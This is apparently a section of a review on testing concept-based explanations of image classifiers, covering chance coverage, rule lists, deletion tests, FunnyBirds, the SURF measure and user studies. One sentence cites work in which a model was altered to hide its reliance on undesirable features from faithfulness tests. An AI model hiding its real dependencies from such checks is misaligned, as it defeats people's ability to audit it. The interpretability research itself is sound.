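A small vocabulary can also produce high coverage by chance. Nine part names allow only 129 sets of up to three names. Suppose a program ignored the network and gave every car photograph five of these sets at random. The 42 training photographs of one model would supply 210 random sets, which would include about 80% of the 129. A test photograph would be uncovered only if all five of its sets were among the missing 20%, which happens in about 3 of 10,000 cases. Coverage would therefore exceed 99.9%, slightly above the reported 99.3%.

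With 150 object names there are more than 560,000 sets of up to three names, and the same procedure would cover only about 0.2% of test images. Chance coverage would be higher for real scenes, since most rooms have walls and floors. Still, 53.5% coverage of scenes is probably stronger evidence of a recurring pattern than 99.3% coverage of cars.

The number of explanations per image matters just as much. With only one random set per photograph, coverage of the cars would fall to 28%. Real explanations are not random, so we can't tell from this calculation how much of the reported coverage is due to chance. A baseline could help measure that, but neither *Beyond Local Explanations* nor Rathore and Tadepalli report one. It could be made by shuffling the part names among the segments of each image and running the greedy search again, or by replacing the segments in each explanation with the same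 number chosen at random. If coverage of cars stayed near 99%, we could learn almost nothing about the network from the original figure.

### Rules about where parts are

Rathore and Tadepalli also turned their explanations into rules about spatial relations, such as "head above body" or "head left of beak". In five-fold cross-validation, these rules covered more bird and car images than rules made of part names did, but fewer images from ImageNet classes. Rathore and Tadepalli left out relations involving the background, which reduced the coverage of the spatial rules.

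In one illustration, the rule {head, body} covers 19% of images and "head above body" covers 54%. The first rule matches only explanations with exactly those two parts, whereas the second matches every explanation that contains both parts in that position, including {head, body, tail}. A rule that accepted any explanation containing both a head and a body would cover at least 54% of images, so these figures don't show that the arrangement of the parts explains more than their presence.

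The rules also don't show that the network uses the arrangement of the parts. "Above" appeared more often than "left of" or "adjacent to", but a bird's head is above its body in most photographs, whatever the network does. Whether the head is to the left or right depends on which way the bird faces. Blurring parts can't test whether the network uses the arrangement, because the other parts stay in place. Testing that would require moving the head to an unusual position and seeing whether the score changes.

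### An ordered list for several classes

Vasu and colleagues handle overlapping rules with a single ordered list for all classes. Each entry pairs a set of objects with a class, and an image gets the class of the first set it matches. To build the list, a program repeatedly picks the set that would assign the wrong class to the fewest remaining images, breaking ties by the number of images explained. If {bed} explains 26 bedrooms and 2 living rooms, while {bathtub} explains 8 bathrooms and nothing else, {bathtub} comes first. A set such as {head}, shared by 200 bird species, would come near the end of a list for birds, if at all. Images that match no set get the most common class.

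The researchers tested the method on PASCAL-Part and the ten most common scene types in ADE20K, with VGG-19 and the transformer ViT-B. The table shows how often the list gave the same class as the network, and two measures of the underlying explanations.

| Images | Network | Same class as the network | Fidelity⁺ (lower is better) | Fidelity⁻ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 0.113 | 0.992 |
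| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 0.314 | 1.029 |
| PASCAL-Part | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 0.219 | 0.961 |
| PASCAL-Part | ViT-B | 53.5% | 0.339 | 0.955 |

Vasu and colleagues take the best result, 75.7%, to mean that the list explains about 85% of the network's behaviour, because the network is right only about 90% of the time. This adjustment seems mistaken. The list is meant to reproduce the network's answers, right or wrong, so the network's errors don't limit how closely it can match them, and the relevant figure is 75.7%.

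The ordered list is a stricter test than coverage, and parts do worse on it than scene objects do. That makes sense because a bathtub is much stronger evidence of a bathroom than a head is of any particular animal.

### What the two fidelity values measure

*GLARE* cites the values 0.113 and 0.992 as evidence that its explanations are faithful to the network, but doesn't define them. They come from the first row of the table above, and Vasu and colleagues define both as shares of the original class score. Fidelity⁺ is the share left after removing every concept that appears in the image's explanations, an average of 11.3% here. Fidelity⁻ is the share left when only one explanation remains visible, which was 99.2%.

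The second number is weak evidence because the search accepts only explanations that preserve at least 95% of the score, so the average has to be high.

Fidelity⁺ is more informative, because the search doesn't select for it. Its standard deviation is 0.297, more than twice the average, so it must vary widely between images. If the score fell to zero in 89% of images and didn't change in the other 11%, the average would be about the same and the standard deviation would be 0.31. The true pattern could be similar, with the explanations missing most of the evidence in about one image in nine.

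A low value can also result from removing most of the picture. If an image has eight objects and its explanations together mention seven of them, removing those seven leaves almost nothing for the network to recognise. Vasu and colleagues don't report a comparison with removing the same number of randomly chosen objects.

### What is necessary as well as sufficient

A sufficient part need not be necessary. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a flicker whenever it shows a head, or a beak and a wing together, and a given photograph shows all three. The minimal sufficient sets are {head} and {beak, wing}. Hiding only the head doesn't change the classification, because the beak and wing are still visible. To change it, one has to hide the head and either the beak or the wing.

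*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* searches for two kinds of concept set. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, and one of the paper's algorithms uses this to search for both kinds together.

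The method erases concepts from the network's activations instead of blurring the photograph. It takes concept vectors from CLIP's text network, so it needs no concept labels. It also learns a linear conversion between the classifier's activations and CLIP's. Erasing a single concept vector $c$ of length 1 from the activations $z$ gives $z - (c \cdot z)\,c$. For $z = (3, 4)$ and $c = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$.

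Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for every combination of the other concepts being present or absent. With a vocabulary of 200 concepts and a set of two, checking this would take $2^{198}$ tests. The paper therefore assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original one, so one test with all the other concepts erased is enough.

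For most groups of images studied, such as correctly classified cars or lakes mistaken for pasture, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. This is less surprising because, as with the car parts, coverage is easy when each image has many chances to match. For the lakes, one combination of methods found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image.

Unlike the 2025 papers, this paper tests whether explanations also apply to unrelated images. When it combined images from different groups, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the mixture than of its own group. A rule that applied equally to all images, like {head} for 200 species, would have covered the same share of both.

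Some of the explanations are still hard to believe. Those with the highest coverage included {fairy} and {coal} for satellite images of annual crops, and {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} for ships. The paper suggests that such cases can reveal irrelevant features that a network relies on, but also notes that errors in the conversion to CLIP may explain some differences between networks. A network seems unlikely to use sausages to recognise ships, so the direction that CLIP associates with "sausage" may overlap with some other property, much as a direction called "snow" can respond to brightness.

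VisionLogic, the method in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), also works inside the network. It turns neurons in the last layer into yes-or-no conditions, combines these into rules for a class, and uses interventions to check which visual concept each neuron stands for.

Work on formal explanations uses the stricter sense of "global", in which a sufficient set of features must determine the prediction for every possible input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* shows that if two sets are sufficient in this sense, the features they share are also sufficient, so there is only one minimal set. For the flicker network above, it is {head, beak, wing}. This set includes every feature the network uses, but it doesn't show which combinations lead to the answer "flicker".

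A global set of this kind can be easier to find than explanations of single inputs. For decision trees, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that a fast algorithm can find a minimal global set in a probabilistic version of the problem, while finding a minimal set for a single input is NP-hard.

### Asking questions about the explanations

A greedy list discards most of the explanations the search found. *GLARE* instead stores them in a database, so users can ask how often a bed appears in explanations of bedrooms, or which objects distinguish kitchens from dining rooms. A language model translates each question into SQL, a standard database query language. A second model turns the result into a sentence, and the system shows example images with the relevant objects highlighted.

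The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B to translate questions into queries, using 50,000 computer-generated questions of 24 types. On 500 new questions of the same types, 95.2% of its queries returned the correct result, compared with 74.4% for a set of hand-written text patterns and 0.2% for the same model without this training. On misspelled questions, the trained model was correct 79.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the text patterns.

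These figures apply to questions much like those in training. On 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or of new types, only 35.0% of the results were correct. The model answered 12% of informally worded questions correctly and none of those with a double negation. Because 99.3% of its queries ran without an error, almost two thirds of the 300 questions produced a wrong result with no error message. Showing a plain description of each query beside the answer could help users notice when the query doesn't match their question.

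Even a correct result needs a comparison to be meaningful. In one example, a user asks which objects appear together with sculptures in living rooms and finds that walls do in 12 of 15 cases (80%). If walls appear in 80% of all living-room explanations, this result has nothing to do with sculptures. The user can check this with the explanations in the database, but has to think of doing so.

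## Testing whether an explanation matches the model and helps people

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes. A rule can cover nearly every photograph of a class and still misdescribe the classifier. Plausibility is how much sense an explanation makes to people, and usefulness is how much it helps them with a task, such as spotting wrong predictions. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others.

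Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of an albatross 10 points: 8 for the sea, 1 for the wing and 1 for the beak. A birdwatcher would find the explanation "wing or beak" plausible, but it leaves out 80% of the score. It might even seem useful, because most photographs of albatrosses show the sea, so people who look for the right wings and beaks would usually predict the classifier's answer. But they would be wrong about an albatross on a grassy nest. "Sea" is a more faithful explanation and would help someone repair the classifier, although the birdwatcher might think it absurd.

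Blurring can produce the misleading list of parts. Blurred sea is still a smooth blue surface, so the classifier may still give the fully blurred photograph 8 points. With a threshold of 90%, a search for minimal sufficient explanations needs 9 points. Revealing either the wing or the beak adds the missing point, so the search reports {wing} and {beak} but not the sea. Scoring the fully blurred photograph first would reveal the problem, because most of the score remains with no part of the bird visible.

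### Removing concepts or keeping them

A deletion test removes concepts in order of their supposed importance and records the score after each step. If a score of 10 comes from the beak (5), the wing (3) and the tail (2), removing them in that order gives 10, 5, 2 and 0, an average of 4.25. The reverse order gives 10, 8, 5 and 0, an average of 5.75. A lower average means a better ranking. An insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order, so a higher average is better.

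*CRAFT* runs both tests on activations instead of pixels, by setting the amount of a concept to zero and rebuilding the activations. On more than 100,000 images, ranking concepts by their Sobol indices gave better curves than ranking by TCAV scores. This supports the Sobol ranking, but comparing two rankings of the same concepts cannot show whether the list of concepts is complete. The size of the drop in score matters as well as the order, because in the albatross example, removing the wing and then the beak lowers the score only from 10 to 8.

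Published deletion scores are hard to compare because almost every method has its own test. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) reports that ACE paints the removed pixels grey, MCD fills them with generated content, and HU-MCD hides them inside the network. CDISCO, which finds concepts by singular value decomposition, has one test that greys out pixels and another that sets some of the network's weights to zero.

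### The objection to masked images

A classifier learns from photographs, and none of them look like a bird with a grey rectangle for a head. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing head or the unfamiliar rectangle. Kumar and Ahuja add that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, as with the blurred sea. They also cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. Deleting a concept from the activations instead of the pixels does not solve the problem, because setting it to zero can create activations that no photograph would produce. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and do not use them.

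One response is to fill the gap with something realistic. A generative model can paint over a removed beak, but if it has to replace the background of an albatross, it may well paint more sea. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that averaging the score over many different fillings is more accurate, but this takes a lot of computation.

Another approach is to train the classifier on images with missing pieces, so that such images are no longer unusual. This works for a new classifier, but retraining an existing one produces a different classifier, which may rely on different parts.

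Comparing the result with random removal takes much less work. If hiding the beak lowers the score by 5 points, while hiding other patches of the same size and shape lowers it by 0.5 on average, the odd look of a hidden patch can't explain most of the drop. A score that stays high with most of the image hidden is also hard to attribute to the image's odd look, although the method must check that hiding a region removes its information. Rejecting every deletion test therefore seems too strict, but a deletion score without a comparison is weak evidence.

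### Synthetic birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids masks by using computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 artificial species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with random backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints, and it can render any bird again without its beak. Half of the training images had between zero and five parts removed at random, so birds without beaks were not unusual inputs for the networks. For those images, training treated every species that matched the remaining parts as correct.

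To measure what the researchers call correctness, they remove one part at a time and record how far the score falls. They then compare the order of these drops with the order of importance in the explanation. If $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$, and there are $N$ images, then

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

If an explanation ranks the parts as beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and the true order is wings, tail, beak, feet, eyes, the rank correlation is 0.7 and the correctness is 0.85. Random orders have an average correctness of 0.5.

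The completeness score combines several checks, including whether the prediction stays the same when only the listed parts remain and whether it changes when they are removed. The contrastivity score measures whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each, and guessing would again score 0.5. The table shows some of the 24 combinations of network and explanation method tested.

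| Explanation | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet (adds up evidence from small patches) | its own | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| RISE (hides random regions) | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| ProtoPNet | its own | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

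Every method was weak on correctness. RISE scored highest, at 0.79, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. The methods were better at finding important parts than at ranking them. Grad-CAM's results also varied a lot between networks, so a good result on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

ProtoPNet's 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, which is worse than a random order. Converting its boxes into scores for parts may explain some of this, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution when comparing different kinds of explanation. But in a direct check of 1,000 patches in test images, only 510 shared a part with the prototype they matched. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five parts.

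ProtoPNet nevertheless did well when the researchers kept or removed the parts it listed. Keeping them preserved the prediction in 91% of images, and removing them changed it in 92%. One reason is that its explanations listed 42% of the parts and background objects that made almost no difference to the score. A test that rewards complete lists therefore also needs to penalize long ones.

The test removes parts one at a time, as if they acted separately, so it can miss parts that replace one another, such as the flicker's head and its beak and wing in the earlier example. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

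FunnyBirds also can't reproduce the albatross problem, because its random backgrounds contain no information about the species. For all but one of the networks, at least 99% of background objects made almost no difference to the score. A method whose explanations leave out the background therefore has an advantage here, but would fail on the albatross. The program that draws the birds could presumably give some species their own scenery, which would test this.

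### What is wrong with earlier surrogate tests

Instead of removing anything, one can try to predict the network's output from the explanation. This requires a surrogate, a calculation that turns the concepts back into class scores. Kumar and Ahuja examined the surrogates used to evaluate ICE and ConceptSHAP, the method that Yeh and colleagues proposed with their completeness score. They found three faults in both:

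- The calculation is too complicated. Both surrogates rebuild the activations and pass them through the network's last layer, and ConceptSHAP trains an extra network with about a million parameters to do so. A person who reads the explanation cannot do this in their head.
- The calculation ignores the importance scores. An explanation could assign all the importance to the wrong concept without changing the result.
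- The error covers only one class, either the predicted or the correct one.

Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses the simplest calculation that a reader might attempt. Multiply the amount $u_{c,j}$ of each concept in the image by its importance $\alpha_{c,j}$ for class $c$, and add the results:

$$\hat{s}_c = b_c + \sum_j \alpha_{c,j}\,u_{c,j}$$

This calculation has no trained parameters. SURF then compares the estimates with the network's real scores $s_c$ and probabilities $p_c$ over all $C$ classes, and averages both errors over the test images:

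$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c |s_c - \hat{s}_c|, \qquad \mathrm{EMD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - \hat{p}_c|$$

The first is the mean absolute error (MAE) of the class scores. The second, a form of earth mover's distance (EMD), is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does. If the network's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the EMD is 0.2. Both measures are needed because each can miss something. If the surrogate's class scores are all 3 higher than the network's, the probabilities are the same, so the EMD is 0 while the MAE is 3. An error in the score of an unlikely class may also hardly affect the probabilities.

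### A check with random explanations

Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on three artificial ones. They used a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs into 101 object classes. The first explanation was perfect: each class had a single concept, copied from the network's weights for that class. The second replaced the importances with random numbers, and the third replaced the concepts as well. A sound measure should give no error for the first explanation and larger errors for the other two. The table gives the EMD, averaged over ten runs.

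| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's, original training | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP's, trained to reduce score errors | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| ICE's | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's original measure rated the completely random explanation as the best of the three. Its extra network could apparently extract the answer from random concepts, so the score is a poor measure of the explanation. ICE's measure couldn't detect when the importances were random. Only SURF ranked the explanations correctly.

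With random importances, SURF's surrogate still chose the same class as the network in 97.5% of images. The random importances lay between 0 and 1, probably much smaller than the real ones, and small scores give nearly equal probabilities. If a network gives its top class a probability of 0.89, equal probabilities for all 101 classes give an EMD of about 0.88. A high EMD can therefore mean that the importances are wrong, or only that they are too small.

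### How seven methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts without labels, using five concepts per class. In the table, rank correlation measures how well the surrogate reproduces the network's ranking of all the classes.

| Method | EMD | MAE | Rank correlation | Same class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
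| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. It also had more freedom than most of the other methods, because it could describe any image with the best five of its 505 concepts, while they had a fixed five for each class. The supplement to the preprint, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), repeats the test on two older networks. The autoencoder again had the lowest EMD, 0.567 on VGG11 and 0.226 on InceptionV3.

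Two further tasks gave mixed results. On a network that detects facial attributes such as hair colour, MCD's surrogate agreed with the network for 96.6% of attributes, the autoencoder's for 81.9%, ICE's for 76.1%, CDISCO's and ConceptSHAP's for close to 50%, and CRAFT's for 19.6%. On a network that estimates age, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. For comparison, the network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

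Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, and give two main reasons. Most methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts for "flicker" fit a photograph of a car badly. Most also don't require the concepts to reproduce the model's scores. MCD and HU-MCD account for the whole score only by including a remainder that has no meaning for people, and SURF leaves this remainder out.

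Another likely reason is that some importances were not designed for this calculation. In the earlier example of a bird with a twig, a unit of "beak" was worth 5 points and a unit of "twig" 2, so 1 unit of beak and 0.5 of twig gave a score of 6. The Sobol indices for that image would be 0.96 and 0.04, because they measure shares of variance. SURF would multiply them by the amounts and get 0.98 instead of 6, even though the indices rank the two concepts correctly.

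Sobol indices are also never negative, and neither are CRAFT's amounts. The sum of their products can therefore never count against an attribute, so the surrogate may have marked nearly every attribute as present. That would explain why CRAFT did worse than random guessing on faces, if most attributes are absent from most faces. The result still shows that a reader who multiplies and adds CRAFT's numbers will be badly misled, but it does not show that CRAFT finds the wrong concepts.

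Using more concepts did not always help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, which suggests when to stop adding concepts. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP improved little or got worse on at least one error. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, which qualifies the HU-MCD paper's claim that it is more faithful.

SURF applies only to a network's final layer. It does not measure whether people understand the concepts, as Kumar and Ahuja stress, and it can't assess rules such as "head and wing, or beak and tail", because they give no class scores.

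### Can people use lists of concepts?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 crowd workers. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes and guessed which of four classes the network had chosen for each one. Three groups, given 8, 16 or 32 concepts, first ticked the ones they could see in the photograph, and a program used the ticks to update each class's score. A fourth group saw ten example photographs per class instead.

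| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the network's output | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

To calculate the accuracies for concepts, the program used each participant's ticks to score the classes and took the highest-scoring class as their answer, rather than using their own guesses. The researchers had selected photographs for which correct ticks would always lead to the network's answer, so every error came from a participant missing a concept or ticking one wrongly. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary photographs, where the explanation can be wrong.

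The lead of 4.8 percentage points that 8 concepts had over example photographs could easily be due to chance. Individual accuracies had standard deviations of 23.9 points with the concepts and 30.2 with the examples. If each group had about 31 people, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

The researchers also asked participants to choose between simpler explanations and ones that correctly explained more of the network's predictions. In total, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts (28%, 33% and 21% respectively), and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using no more than 32. A vocabulary of eight or nine bird parts is well within that limit, but the study shows that people can overlook concepts even in a short list.

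### Learning to predict a classifier

*CRAFT* reports a stricter test of usefulness. Participants first study photographs with a classifier's predictions and explanations. They then predict its answers for new photographs without any explanation, so to do well they must have learned something general about the classifier. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations did not help.

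| Explanation | Husky or wolf (biased classifier) | Kinds of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRAFT* | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| *CRAFT*, without maps of single images | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Best heat map method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, people's average accuracy at predicting the classifier rose from about 62% without explanations to 94% with *CRAFT*. A plausible but wrong list of concepts would not have produced this improvement. For leaves, *CRAFT* was barely better than the best heat maps. No method helped for foxes, a task chosen for its complex failures. People who saw *CRAFT*'s concepts for that task were right only about 52% of the time, close to guessing. These results suggest that concepts help most when a classifier relies on something simple that people can recognise once they see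 it.

In a separate experiment, volunteers saw an image crop and chose whether it fitted better with a concept or one of its sub-concepts. About three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. This result supports splitting concepts into more uniform groups, but the experiment did not test whether the groups help people understand the classifier.

### Prototypes and misplaced trust

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied explanations of bird and object classifiers with 950 crowd workers. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four explanations for the same image, each supporting a different class, and chose the one for the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to use the explanations. The table gives the results for birds. The last column covers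 only photographs that the network classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. If a ProtoPNet is right for 80% of photographs and a user accepts only the predictions that look convincing, about 85% of the accepted predictions would be right by these figures. That is a small improvement for the effort of checking every prediction.

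Participants' ratings of how similar patches looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). The researchers found no significant relation for ProtoPNet either. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so difficulty with the tree format can't explain ProtoTree's poor results.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for using overly fine ratings, grouping the prototypes by class and hiding the similarity values that the network uses. The criticism of the ratings weakens the correlations more than it weakens the other results. There is a good reason to hide the similarity values, because they would give away the network's answer when participants choose between four explanations. Still, Kim and colleagues had to simplify both kinds of prototype explanation because pilot participants found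 them overwhelming, so their results apply to the simplified versions.

### Showing matches between photographs

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested explanations that match patches of a photograph to patches of training images. Their classifiers find the 50 training images most similar to the photograph, re-rank them by their five best pairs of matching patches, and choose the most common class among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five of these images with the matching patches marked.

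One study tested six kinds of explanation on two image collections, ImageNet and CUB, with about 60 people for each combination. Each person judged 30 predictions, drawn from equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Explanations that marked correspondences between images were more useful than similar images found without patch matching, and they helped people reject wrong predictions more accurately than any other kind. When the classifier decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, the team was more accurate than either alone.

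These classifiers use the matches to reach their answer, but the matches don't show everything that affects it. The first selection of 50 images uses features of the whole photograph, so a photograph of an albatross may be compared mainly with other birds at sea. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier that uses only whole-image features labelled an ibex "parachute" because of the clouds and blue sky behind it. Re-ranking by patches corrected that mistake, but it can't bring back a training image that the first selection left out.

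### Nobody has yet tested the part names in these studies

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing explanations made of named parts. One of their classifiers matches five marked bird parts: beak, neck, right wing, right foot and tail. It classified 81.54% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 83.27% for the version that selects its own patches, but they did not test its explanations on people. The user studies of HU-MCD (2025) and *ConEx* (2026) tested whether people recognise concepts, not whether they can predict the classifier's output. None of these studies gave people rules such as "head and wing, or beak and tail".

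A better test of these rules would be to ask participants which of two changes lowers the classifier's score more, such as covering the beak or replacing the sea with grass. Asking them to name the predicted species from a rule would be unfair, since many species can share the same rule. Some participants would see the rules and others would see example photographs. One of the classifiers would rely on the background, and participants would not be told this. If individual accuracies varied as much as in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, where the standard deviation was about 24 points, each group would need about 90 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.
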